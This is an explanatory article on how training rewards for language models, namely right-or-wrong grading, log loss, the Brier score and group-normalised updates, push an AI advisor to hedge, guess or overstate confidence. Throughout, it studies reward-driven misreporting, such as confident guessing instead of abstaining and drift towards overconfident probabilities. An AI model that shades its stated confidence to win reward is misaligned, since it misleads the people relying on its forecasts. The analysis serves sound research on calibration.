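# How training objectives shape an AI advisor's incentive to hedge or commit

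## What is hedging, and how does training affect it?

Hedging means answering with less than full commitment, whether by adding "probably", giving a probability instead of a plain answer, speaking vaguely, or declining to answer. Doctors, analysts and weather forecasters hedge, and so do large language models, the text-producing AI systems that many people and firms now consult for advice. How often a model hedges, and in what form, depends largely on its training objective, the numerical score that its developers choose and train it to improve.

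Suppose a firm asks an advisor whether a supplier will deliver a batch of parts on time. After reviewing the supplier's record and conditions on the shipping route, the advisor believes the chance is 70%. It can say "yes", which commits it to one answer and expresses no doubt. It can say "70%". It can say "it could go either way", which is so vague that no outcome could prove it wrong. Or it can abstain by saying "I can't say". When the advisor is a language model, "believes" means the estimate that its processing supports, even if it writes something different.

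### Two senses of "hedging"

In everyday use, hedging means showing doubt. *Hedging*, an overview of linguistic research on the website of Germany's Viadrina University, traces the linguistic term to the early 1970s, when George Lakoff applied it to expressions such as "sort of" that loosen a category (a penguin is sort of a bird). Later linguists widened it to cover a speaker's commitment to a whole statement. Prince, Frader and Bosk, who studied how physicians talk to one another, distinguished "his feet were sort of blue", which makes the claim itself less precise, from "I think his feet were blue", which keeps the claim exact but shows less commitment to it. Some hedges are meant to be polite to the listener. Others protect the speaker, who can later say that the claim was only tentative if it turns out to be false.

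In meteorology, hedging instead means forecasting something other than what you expect. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, described forecasters who were "hedging" or "playing the system" in this way because it was often easier to work out how a forecast would affect their score than what the weather would be. Murphy and Epstein defined the term in 1967. As Jolliffe and Stephenson restate the definition in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, a forecaster who believes the probability is *q* and announces *p* is hedging whenever *p* differs from *q*.

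That definition doesn't depend on whether the advisor expresses doubt. An advisor that believes 70% and says "70%" hedges in the everyday sense but not in the meteorologists' sense. If it says "50%" to stay out of trouble, it hedges in both senses. A flat "yes", if it means 100%, expresses no doubt but still differs from the belief. From here on, "hedge" has its everyday meaning, and "shading" means reporting something other than one's real belief because doing so brings a greater reward.

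| Reply, given a belief of 70% | Shows doubt? | Departs from the belief? |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | No | Yes, if the firm takes it as certainty |
| "70%" | Yes | No |
| "50%" | Yes | Yes |
| "It could go either way" | Yes | Unclear: the words fit 40% about as well as 70% |
| "I can't say" | Yes | Withholds the belief altogether |

Jolliffe points out in *Playing the score*, a set of conference slides, that a forecaster who thinks in probabilities but answers yes or no always departs from true belief. This makes the forecast more definite, which is the opposite of everyday hedging, and the forecaster may do it without seeking a better score. In *Equitability Revisited*, Hogan, Ferro and colleagues (2010) describe how Murphy and Daan proposed handling this in 1985, with an agreed rule for turning a probability into a flat answer, such as "say yes if the chance is above 50%". If the firm knows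 the rule, a "yes" misleads nobody but carries less information than the probability. If the firm doesn't know the rule, it may take "yes" to mean near-certainty and skip precautions that a 30% risk would justify.

Jolliffe also quotes two positions from Murphy and Epstein's paper. The first is that forecasters should express their true beliefs, and the second is that forecasters who face a particular scoring system can be expected to shade their forecasts to get the best score. Both are plausible, but they are compatible only under scoring rules that don't reward shading, which statisticians call proper. The second position is more pressing for language models because a model's score during training determines how it will answer next time, whereas a human forecaster, as Brier noted, can ignore a bad scoring system.

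### Calibration and sharpness

An advisor can report its belief faithfully and still be of little use, because the belief may be wrong or uninformative. *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguishes three ways to judge a forecast: how well it matches the forecaster's judgment, how well it matches events, and how much it benefits people who make decisions.

Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, when a well-calibrated advisor gives deliveries a 70% chance of arriving on time, about 70% of them do. Brier's data include a series of 85 rain forecasts that were clearly miscalibrated, since it rained only half the time when the forecaster gave a probability of 80% or more. Sharpness is how far forecasts move from the base rate, the long-run frequency of the event, towards 0 or 1. It depends only on the forecasts, whereas checking calibration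 also requires the outcomes.

An advisor can easily be perfectly calibrated without any insight into individual cases. Suppose 70 of 100 orders arrive on time. An advisor that gives every order a 70% chance of arriving on time is perfectly calibrated but has zero sharpness. A second advisor gives 60 of the orders a 90% chance, and 54 of them arrive on time. It gives the other 40 a 40% chance, and 16 of them arrive on time. This advisor is also perfectly calibrated, and its forecasts show the firm which orders are more likely to be late.

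The difference between the advisors can save the firm money. Suppose a late delivery costs the firm $5,000 and a $2,000 backup order prevents that loss entirely. Backup is worth buying when the chance of lateness exceeds 2,000/5,000, or 40%. The first advisor implies a 30% chance of lateness every time, so the firm never buys backup and loses 30 × $5,000 = $150,000, the same as if it had consulted its own records. With the second advisor, the firm spends $80,000 on backup for the 40 doubtful orders and loses $30,000 to six late deliveries among the rest, for a total of $110,000. Wilks states the general condition in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts* that forecasts have economic value only if some of them lead to a different decision from the one the baseline information recommends.

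A test of calibration alone can miss all of this. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) simulated four forecasters over 10,000 rounds. One knew the current state of the system and issued the ideal forecast. The "climatological forecaster" issued the same long-run distribution every round, and the other two had systematic biases. A standard calibration check produced nearly identical results for all four, so the researchers recommend looking for the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated.

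The supplier example has the same ambiguity. A reply of "70%" could be a careful estimate for this order or the supplier's long-run average, and the firm can't tell which from the number alone.

### How developers train a language model

Training usually begins with pretraining, in which the model reads an enormous amount of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every token, which may be a fragment of a word). Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. Pretraining is scored by log loss, which is a proper scoring rule. But the probabilities are for words, and the model typically writes a reply by drawing one word after another from them, so a belief spread over many possible dates comes out as one definite date.

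*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that pretraining should lead to some false statements even if the training text contains none. A model that cannot reliably tell valid statements from invalid ones will also generate invalid ones, at a rate of at least roughly twice its error rate as a classifier. This is clearest for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would predict text very poorly, and pretraining optimises only for prediction.

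In the next stage, imitation, people write or select examples of good replies, and the same next-word procedure trains the model to reproduce them, including their hedges. If the writers answer questions about suppliers with "about 70%", the model will tend to do so too. But the writers hedge according to what they themselves know. An expert who is sure of a fact states it without a hedge, and a model trained on such answers can pick up the confident tone without the knowledge.

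Reinforcement learning, which usually follows, does not need an example reply to copy. The model produces several replies to a question, and a grading procedure gives each one a number, called the reward. Training then makes replies with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. The reward may come from an answer key, a program that tests the model's code, or a second network that has learned which answers people prefer.

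An "incentive" here means any behavior that the reward makes more frequent, and doesn't imply a motive. Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students who guess in exams. The scoring arithmetic is the same, but students guess because they know how the exam is marked, while a model can come to guess without knowing how it is scored, because training reinforced earlier guesses that happened to be right.

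### The right-or-wrong reward

The simplest reward gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". It suits tasks such as mathematics, where a program can compare the model's answer with a known correct one.

In the supplier example, "yes" is correct with probability 0.7, so its average reward is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. "No" would earn 0.3 on average. "I can't say" and "it could go either way" earn 0 whether or not the parts arrive, and so does a bare "70%" if the grader looks for a yes or a no. Suppose that early in training the model gives "yes" and the three replies that earn 0 equally often to questions of this kind. Its average reward is then 0.7/4 = 0.175. "Yes" earns 0.525 more than that and each of the others earns 0.175 less, so training shifts the model towards "yes".

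The same conclusion holds at any confidence above zero, not only at 70%. If the model's best guess has probability *p* of being right, guessing scores *p* on average and abstaining scores 0. Even for a stranger's birthday, where *p* may be no more than 1/365, a guess beats an abstention. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never optimal under such grading, whatever a test-taker believes about the correct answer, because an abstention always scores 0 and at least one other reply has some chance of scoring 1. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reaches the same result. These results describe the best possible policy, and experiments are needed to show how closely a trained model approaches it.

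A model that reached this optimum would also stop conveying how confident it is. Its best reply is "yes" whether its confidence is 55% or 99%. With the costs given earlier, the firm should buy backup at 55%, where the chance of lateness is 45%, but not at 99%. The firm can't tell from the reply which case it is in.

Right-or-wrong marking is also the norm in benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine use this marking and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its rubric may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains some made-up content. Suppose two models both know 60 answers out of 100. One abstains on the other 40. The other guesses and gets a quarter of them right, so it scores 70 against 60 while making 30 false statements. Developers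 who want high scores will favour the guesser. This is a reasonable account of why confident errors persist, and it is the theme of the version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). However, benchmarks affect models less directly than rewards do, because they change a model only through what developers do with the scores.

A small demonstration by Kalai and colleagues has a similar limitation. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A reward for guessing would be expected to produce such errors, but pretraining alone could also produce them, so the example cannot show which stage of training caused them.

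More capable models will have fewer occasions to guess, but still some. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language companion to the paper, argues that accuracy will never reach 100% because some real-world questions have answers that no model of any size could find. Whether a ship will meet a storm next week is close to being such a question, so an advisor on deliveries will always have some doubt to report or conceal.

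Right-or-wrong reward discourages abstaining only because a wrong answer scores no lower than "I can't say". If wrong answers lost points, abstaining would score better on average than guessing at low confidence. The reward puts no direct pressure on the confidence a model states beside its answer. If the grader checks only the "yes", then "yes, 70% sure" and "yes, 99% sure" get the same score, so the stated confidence can be far too high or far too low without affecting the reward.

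## How do log loss and the Brier score treat a hedged forecast?

Unlike the right-or-wrong reward, log loss and the Brier score compare an advisor's stated probability with what happened. Under both, an advisor that believes an outcome is 70% likely gets the best average score by reporting 70%. They differ in how heavily they penalize other reports, and in whether they penalize excess confidence more than excess caution.

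Let *x* be 1 if the supplier's parts arrive on time and 0 if they don't, and let *p* be the advisor's reported probability of on-time delivery. The Brier score is (*p* − *x*)², where lower is better and the worst possible score is 1. A report of 70% scores 0.09 if the parts arrive on time and 0.49 if they are late. Brier's original formula adds the squared errors for both outcomes, which gives exactly twice these values.

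Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the advisor gave to whatever happened. If the advisor reports a probability *p* that the parts will arrive on time, the loss is −ln *p* if they do and −ln(1 − *p*) if they don't. A report of 70% therefore gives a loss of 0.357 if the parts are on time and 1.204 if they aren't, while a report of 100% gives a loss of zero if it is right and an infinite loss if it is wrong. The idea of scoring people this way goes back to *Rational Decisions* (Good, 1992, a reprint of a 1952 paper), which proposed a method for encouraging accurate probability estimates and noted its connection with information theory.

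### Why the honest report is best

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's real belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

For the Brier score, the proof takes one line of algebra. If the advisor believes the probability is *q* and reports *p*, its expected loss is

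*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the report. It is the loss that even an honest advisor incurs because the outcome is uncertain. The second term, the squared distance between belief and report, is the extra loss from misreporting. It is zero only when the two are equal.

The expected log loss is −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*). Its slope as *p* changes is (*p* − *q*)/(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is negative when the report is below the belief and positive when it is above, so the loss is lowest at *p* = *q*. Subtracting the honest advisor's loss leaves the cost of misreporting:

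*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two, weighted by the belief's probabilities.

Leonard Savage showed in 1971 that all strictly proper scores share essentially the same structure. Plotted against the advisor's belief, from 0 to 1, the expected loss for any fixed report is a straight line. The expected loss from honest reporting is an arch, highest where the advisor is most uncertain. Each report's line touches the arch where belief and report agree and lies above it everywhere else. The gap between them is the extra loss the advisor should expect from misreporting. Gneiting and Raftery prove a rigorous version of this result, stated for rewards instead of losses. Any suitably curved arch gives a strictly proper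 score, so there are infinitely many such scores.

The arch also explains why these scores favour an informed advisor over a calibrated but uninformative one. Of the two calibrated advisors in the earlier example, the one that gives every order a 70% chance has an average Brier score of 0.21 and a log loss of 0.611. The sharper one has a Brier score of 0.15 and a log loss of 0.464. Brier reports a similar gap for ten real rain forecasts. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and on the scale used here the forecaster scored 0.095, while a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.21. An advisor that reports the base rate to be safe gives up that advantage.

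### The price of retreat and of exaggeration

The table shows the expected losses of an advisor that believes the chance of on-time delivery is 70%. "Extra" is the amount above the honest report's loss.

| Report | Expected Brier loss | Extra | Expected log loss | Extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.040 | 0.693 | 0.082 |
| 70% | 0.210 | 0 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.250 | 0.040 | 0.765 | 0.154 |
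| 99% | 0.294 | 0.084 | 1.389 | 0.778 |
| 100% | 0.300 | 0.090 | infinite | infinite |

If an advisor believes an event is 70% likely, hedging to 50% adds as much expected Brier loss as exaggerating to 90%, since both forecasts are 20 percentage points from the belief. Under log loss, the exaggeration adds nearly twice as much expected loss as the hedge. Moving the forecast from 90% to 99% roughly doubles the added Brier loss but multiplies the added log loss by five.

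*Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) explains the Kullback-Leibler divergence through betting. Suppose the advisor must offer fair odds at the probability it reports for punctual delivery, and a bettor who knows that the true chance is 70% bets against the advisor on many orders. On each order, the bettor stakes the share of their money that maximizes its long-run growth. The divergence is the average growth rate of the bettor's money, measured in logarithms. If the advisor reports 50%, the bettor stakes 40% of their money on punctual delivery and gains about 8.6% per order in the long run. If the advisor reports 90%, the bettor backs late delivery instead and gains about 16.6%. If the advisor reports 100%, its odds promise an unlimited payout on late delivery.

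The divergence changes when belief and report trade places, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. The penalty is 0.154 for believing 70% and reporting 90%, but 0.116 for the reverse. According to Gneiting and Raftery, Savage proved that if a proper score for a yes-or-no event has a penalty that never changes under such a swap, the penalty must be proportional to the squared difference between belief and report, as it is for the Brier score.

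The more suitable score depends on how clients use the forecasts. In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers present a formula, drawn from earlier work by Buja and colleagues, for building proper scores for yes-or-no events by weighting each possible cutoff between 0 and 1. A cutoff can represent a client who acts when the probability crosses it. The firm in the supplier example should buy its $2,000 backup whenever the chance of on-time delivery is below 60%. If the advisor believes 70% but reports 50%, the firm spends $2,000 to avoid an expected loss of $1,500 and is $500 worse off. A report of 90% would not hurt this firm. But a second firm that can get the same backup for $1,000 should buy it whenever the chance is below 80%. If the advisor reports 90%, this firm skips the backup and loses $500 on average, while a report of 50% would not hurt it.

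The Brier score gives every cutoff the same weight. Log loss gives a cutoff *t* a weight of 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)), which is 4 at 50%, about 11 at 90% and about 101 at 99%. Log loss therefore fits clients who act on small risks, and the Brier score fits clients whose cutoffs are spread evenly.

The choice between log loss and the Brier score can change which forecaster looks best. Merkle and Steyvers compared ten volunteers who forecast the same 21 world events. The rankings under the two scores had a correlation of only 0.15. One volunteer, who made extreme forecasts that were sometimes wrong, came third under the Brier score and last under log loss. Ten people are too few to say how large such reversals usually are, and earlier studies that Merkle and Steyvers cite found much closer agreement. Statisticians disagree about whether log loss should penalize such errors so heavily. One objection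 is that a forecaster who gives a single event a probability of 0 can never recover if it happens, however good the other forecasts are. Defenders reply that a gambler who stakes everything on a wrong forecast can't recover either.

### Rare events

The scores differ most over small probabilities. Suppose a shipment has a 1% chance of containing a dangerous defect, and the advisor reports 0.1%. The expected Brier loss rises by less than 1%, from 0.00990 to 0.00998, while the expected log loss rises by a quarter, from 0.056 to 0.070. Reporting 50.9% when the belief is 50% is also an error of 0.9 percentage points. It adds the same 0.000081 to the expected Brier loss, but only 0.00016 to the expected log loss, compared with 0.014 for the understated defect risk.

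Understating the risk tenfold can cost a client money. If a $5,000 inspection would prevent a $1 million loss, it is worth buying whenever the risk exceeds 0.5%. A firm that is told the risk is 0.1% when it is actually 1% skips the inspection and is $5,000 worse off on average. An advisor trained on the Brier score has almost no incentive to find out which figure is right, because the reward hardly differs between the two.

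Log loss can still penalise overstating a small risk more than understating it, though by a smaller ratio than the Brier score does. If the true risk is 1%, reporting 10% adds 0.071 to the expected log loss, about five times as much as reporting 0.1%. Under the Brier score, the same overstatement adds a hundred times as much as the understatement.

A developer who cares mainly about rare disasters can also use a proper score that treats events and non-events differently. MacKay describes one for earthquake forecasters that gives 1 − *p* points every time and adds ln *p*, a negative number, if an earthquake happens. Raising the forecast from one in a million to one in ten lowers the regular score by almost a tenth, but it cuts the penalty in an earthquake from 13.8 to 2.3. Forecasters still get the highest expected score by reporting their real belief.

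### How honesty stops paying

Some scores seem just as reasonable but reward an advisor for misreporting its belief. A linear score gives *p*, the reported probability, if the event happens and 1 − *p* if it doesn't. If the advisor believes the event is 70% likely, its expected score is 0.3 + 0.4*p*, which rises with *p*. An honest report of 70% gets an expected score of 0.58, while a report of 100% gets 0.70, the same as a flat "yes" under the right-or-wrong reward. The linear score therefore gives the advisor a reason to commit even though it may report any probability.

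Palfrey and Wang (2007), in *On Eliciting Beliefs in Strategic Games*, compared three scoring rules by paying 48 students to forecast whether players in an earlier experiment chose "green" or "red". A third of the students were paid by a linear score, a third by a version of the Brier score and a third by a log score, and all had to keep their forecasts between 10% and 90%. Under the linear score, 33.2% of forecasts were at one of those limits, compared with 19.6% under Brier and 2.5% under log. The extreme forecasts were not justified, since players chose green only 37% of the time when students paid by the linear score gave it a 90% chance.

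Experience may strengthen the effect. In a laboratory study, Nelson and Bessler (1989) found that people who forecast over many periods exploited an improper score, although beginners sometimes failed to do so in the early periods.

A proper score can also fail to encourage honest forecasts when the forecaster's payment isn't proportional to it. MacKay warns against bonuses for passing a threshold and against winner-takes-all prizes. Near the end of a football forecasting tournament, someone in second place has reason to exaggerate their probabilities, because honest ones are unlikely to close the gap. The leader has reason to be too cautious. MacKay, leading such a tournament with a few games left, submitted more cautious probabilities than the calculations supported, to protect the lead.

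Risk aversion, a willingness to accept lower average pay for steadier pay, has a similar effect. Under the Brier score, an honest report of 70% receives a penalty of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a report of 50% receives 0.25 either way. Suppose a forecaster is paid $100 minus $100 times the Brier score, and values money according to its square root, so that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. If this forecaster believes the probability is 70%, they do best by reporting about 65%. *Lossed in translation* (Offerman and Palley, 2015) lists this kind of bias among the known problems with using proper scores in experiments.

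Risk aversion might also explain why Palfrey and Wang's students gave more cautious forecasts under the log score than under the Brier score. Their forecasts were on average 10.2 percentage points from 50% under the log score and 16.4 under Brier. Both scores are proper, so people who cared only about average pay should have given the same forecasts under each. But a 90% forecast that turned out wrong earned 19 cents under Brier and lost about 4 cents under the log score.

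Sandroni and Shmaya describe a remedy that works even if nobody knows the expert's attitude to risk. The expert receives either a large prize or a small one, and the score sets the probability of the large prize instead of the amount. Because only two payments are possible, the expert can no longer choose a steadier income and does best by maximising the chance of the large prize.

Standard training aims to raise a language model's average reward, but the way a training method processes rewards can also move the best report away from the belief. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models to forecast events, analyses a common method that compares several replies to the same question. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, which leaves the honest report optimal. It often also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards,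 which gives less weight to outcomes for which the rewards vary more. Suppose the model believes there is a 70% chance that the parts will arrive on time, and the rewards vary twice as much when they are late as when they are on time. With large groups, the update then pushes reports towards about 82%. Other patterns of variation push reports in the opposite direction, so dividing by the standard deviation doesn't always cause overconfidence, but it does mean that a proper score isn't enough to make honesty optimal in training.

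### The floor under log loss

Because log loss can be infinite, people who use it often cap it. According to the blog Decision Science News, the decision researcher Robert Winkler treated any probability below 0.001 as 0.001 when scoring people in a 1971 experiment. This limited the loss on any forecast to ln 1,000, or about 6.9.

Ye and colleagues show that a floor at the same value makes the score improper. Suppose the advisor believes there is a 0.05% chance that a shipping container will be lost. It can report 0.05% honestly or claim that the chance is zero. If the container is lost, both reports receive a log loss of 6.9, because the floor raises both probabilities to 0.1%. If it arrives, the honest report receives a loss of 0.0005 and the claim of zero receives none. Claiming zero therefore never scores worse than reporting honestly and nearly always scores slightly better.

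The problem also affects beliefs somewhat above the floor. At a belief of 0.2%, the honest report has an expected loss of 0.0144, while claiming zero has an expected loss of 0.0138. The honest report has the lower expected loss only when the belief is above about 0.27%. The gains from false certainty are tiny, and a trained model might not learn to claim zero, but these are the cases where uncapped log loss would have penalized false certainty most.

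Palfrey and Wang's limits of 10% and 90% avoid this problem by restricting the reports without changing the loss formula. A student who believes 70% still does best by reporting 70%, and one who believes 97% does best by reporting 90%. However, the limits prevent anyone from accurately reporting a risk below 10%. The Brier score never exceeds 1, so it needs neither device. Ye and colleagues used it in their main experiments.

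### What log loss does in pretraining

In pretraining, the model predicts the next word at each point in a text, and its log loss there is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next word.

Log loss suits this task partly because it depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome. When there are more than two possible outcomes, the Brier score also depends on how a forecaster divides the remaining probability. In MacKay's example, two people forecast a football match between Brazil and Ghana, which Brazil wins. The first gave 55% to a Brazil win, 45% to a draw and nothing to a loss. The second gave 50%, 30% and 20%. The second forecaster gets the better Brier score despite giving Brazil's win a lower probability, while the first gets the better log loss.

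Log loss also gives a sentence the same total whether it is scored as a whole or word by word. The probability of a sentence is the probability of its first word, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum.

Minimising log loss over a body of text is maximum likelihood estimation, which Gneiting and Raftery describe as a special case of fitting a model with a proper score. In the settings they consider, the fitted model approaches the true probabilities as the data grow. For a language model, those are the probabilities that particular words follow particular text, so the model learns how often writers hedge.

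Suppose the training text contains 1,000 similar passages in which someone asks whether a supplier will deliver on time. The reply is "yes" in 600 of them, "probably" in 300 and "I can't say" in 100. If nothing else in the passages distinguishes them, the model minimises its log loss by giving those replies probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. This is true however many of the deliveries arrived on time, so the best probability for "yes" would still be 60% if only half of the writers who said it were right. A model that hedged more often than the writers would have a higher loss, even if the extra hedges were warranted.

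The same applies to numerical hedges. A model that writes "there is a 70% chance" produces "70" partly because writers use that number in similar sentences. The model might give the word "70" a probability of 15%, and training with log loss adjusts that 15% to match how often writers choose "70". The loss does not measure whether events described as 70% likely happen 70% of the time.

In some texts, word frequencies do match event frequencies. In a delivery log, the words after "Order 4471 arrived" might be "on time" or "late", and if the log is accurate, those words record what happened. The model's probability for "on time" is then a forecast of the delivery itself, and log loss rewards the model for making that forecast accurate. Much the same is true of an exam paper with its answer key. A pretrained model could therefore give well-calibrated probabilities when completing a delivery log,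 but answer a question about the same supplier as overconfidently as the people whose replies it learned from.

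## Do log and Brier rewards train different forecasters?

Developers can reward a model directly for the probabilities it states by asking about events that took place after its training text ends and scoring each answer against what happened. In theory, log loss and the Brier score produce the same forecaster, since an honest report is optimal under both. In the main controlled comparison, the two rewards produced forecasters that were about equally accurate but made different kinds of error. Other experiments suggest that whether training divides rewards by their standard deviation matters more than which of the two scores it uses.

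### The five-score comparison

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, under five strictly proper scores, changing only the reward between runs. The questions came from news events between July 2024 and January 2026, such as whether the US would suspend its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before March 1, 2026. For each question, the model received summaries of articles published before a cutoff date, reasoned in writing and gave a probability. The researchers trained on 7,076 questions and tested on 965 others, sampling five forecasts for each.

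Besides log loss and the Brier score, the researchers used the spherical score and two Beta scores. The spherical score gives a forecast of *p* a score of *p*/√(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²) if the event happens. The Beta scores give some probability cutoffs for action more weight than others. Beta(2,8) gives the most weight to cutoffs near 12.5%, while Beta(8,8) puts about 97% of its weight between 25% and 75%.

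Lower values are better in every column of the results table. Expected calibration error is the average gap between the stated probability and how often the events happened, calculated across ten bands of forecasts.

| Training reward | Calibration error | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.110 | 0.186 | 0.559 |
| Log | 0.043 | 0.165 | 0.513 |
| Brier | 0.057 | 0.165 | 0.519 |
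| Spherical | 0.054 | 0.168 | 0.527 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.045 | 0.168 | 0.522 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.095 | 0.173 | 0.554 |

All five rewards improved the model. About 28.5% of the test events happened, so a forecaster that always said 28.5% would have a Brier score of 0.204. The untrained model beat that score by 0.018, and the log- and Brier-trained models beat it by 0.039, so training did more than teach the model to forecast the base rate.

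The histograms of forecasts show that the trained models gave low probabilities substantially more often than the untrained one, and middle and high probabilities less often. Moving from 40% to 10% on an event that probably won't happen is a step towards commitment, so the models hedged less on unlikely events. Their calibration also improved.

The log- and Brier-trained models' Brier scores differ by 0.0005, which is far too small to be meaningful, since the 95% confidence interval for either model's improvement over the untrained one is about 0.02 wide. The clearest difference between rewards is that the model trained with the Beta(8,8) score is poorly calibrated. A likely reason is that this score gives a cutoff of 50% over 100 times as much weight as a cutoff of 15%. It therefore barely distinguishes a 5% forecast from a 15% one, even though most of the events in the data didn't happen.

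### Bias, information and noise

Two forecasters can have the same Brier score for different reasons. Turtel and colleagues separated these reasons with a method that two members of the team, Ville Satopää and Philip Tetlock, had helped develop for human forecasters. The method divides a difference in Brier score into three parts.

Bias is a consistent tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Information is how much forecasts vary with the outcomes, for example by being higher for deliveries that arrive on time. Noise is variation unrelated to the outcomes, as when an advisor says 60% one day and 80% the next on the same evidence. The method assumes that normally distributed variables underlie the forecasts and outcomes, so its estimates of these quantities depend partly on that assumption.

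The next table shows how much each part contributed to the improvement, as a percentage of the untrained model's estimated Brier score. A negative number means the part got worse.

| Training reward | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

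Most of the improvement under both the log and Brier rewards came from reduced bias. Since the trained models also gave low probabilities more often, the untrained model had probably been overestimating how often events would happen. The rest of the gain came from steadier forecasts in the log-trained model and more informative forecasts in the Brier-trained model.

Taking the mean or median of several forecasts removes some noise but can't add information that none of them contains. When Turtel and colleagues used the median of five forecasts, the Brier-trained model's score improved from 0.1648 to 0.1610 and the log-trained model's from 0.1653 to 0.1627. A firm that acts on a single forecast has some reason to prefer the log-trained model, but it may do slightly better with the Brier-trained one if it can ask five times.

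Training involves random choices, so the researchers repeated the log and Brier runs with three random seeds each. The average calibration error was 0.043 under log and 0.066 under Brier, but the runs overlapped, with the worst log run at 0.063 and the best Brier run at 0.059. The log-trained models also had a slightly better average Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662), the reverse of the main comparison. On average, the two groups were equally good at ranking events that happened above events that didn't. The difference in the kind of error was more consistent, with the Brier-trained models again having more information and the log-trained models less noise and less bias.

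### Why the same optimum can produce different models

Proper scores all favor the honest report, but they differ in how strongly they correct each kind of mistake. Log loss penalizes extreme overconfidence far more heavily than the Brier score does. With unlimited training, both scores would still lead a sufficiently flexible model to the honest report. Turtel and colleagues trained for only 200 steps of 32 questions each, slightly less than one pass through the data. After so little training, the order in which a model corrects its mistakes can still affect the result.

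Log and Brier rewards also differ when training compares forecasts within a group. For each question, the model produced eight forecasts, and training subtracted the group's average reward from each forecast's reward. Suppose the forecasts in a smaller group put the chance of an on-time delivery at 60%, 70%, 80% and 99%, and the parts arrive late.

| Forecast | Brier reward, relative to group average | Log reward, relative to group average |
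|---|---|---|
| 60% | +0.26 | +1.17 |
| 70% | +0.13 | +0.88 |
| 80% | −0.02 | +0.47 |
| 99% | −0.36 | −2.52 |

The update makes the 80% forecast slightly less likely under the Brier reward. Under the log reward it makes that forecast more likely, because the 99% forecast pulls the group's average down so far. If the true chance is 70%, the 70% forecast still scores best under both rewards once on-time deliveries are counted too. But a short training run has a limited number of groups, and in each one the log reward mainly makes the outlier less likely. This might explain why log-trained models give steadier answers, although Turtel and colleagues did not test this.

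Clipping also changes the rewards. The researchers treated any forecast below 0.1% as 0.1% and any above 99.9% as 99.9%. Unlike the one-sided floor discussed earlier, this gives a forecast of zero the same score as an honest 0.05%, whatever happens. A forecaster therefore gains nothing from false certainty, but the reward doesn't discourage it either.

The models' answers also came to differ in length, averaging about 2,700 tokens for the Beta(8,8) model, 1,090 for the Brier model and 450 for the log model. Some of the differences in forecasting might therefore come from how long the models reasoned.

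### How dividing by the standard deviation causes overconfidence

All five runs used Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) that omits the division by the group's standard deviation. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) showed in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that this division can make a model extremely overconfident even when the reward is a proper score.

Suppose the chance of on-time delivery is 70% and the model's sampled forecasts are 69%, 70% and 71%.

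1. Under the log reward, if the parts arrive on time, each extra percentage point earns about 0.014. If they are late, each extra point costs about 0.033.
2. On-time deliveries are more common, and the two effects balance: 0.7 × 0.014 and 0.3 × 0.033 are both about 0.01. On average, training has no reason to move away from 70%.
3. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in size. The 71% forecast now gets about +1.22 if the parts are on time and −1.22 if they are late.
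4. Its average reward is 0.7 × 1.22 − 0.3 × 1.22 = +0.49, so training makes higher forecasts more likely.
5. When the forecasts cluster around 80% or 90%, the same calculation still gives about +0.49, so the pressure continues all the way to the top of the scale.

The division makes a proper score behave something like the linear score from the previous section, which rewards exaggeration. The Brier score has the same problem, since its gains and losses also balance only because a wrong forecast changes the reward more than a right one does. Bereket and Leskovec found that the distortion is small when the sampled forecasts are widely spread and grows as they get closer together.

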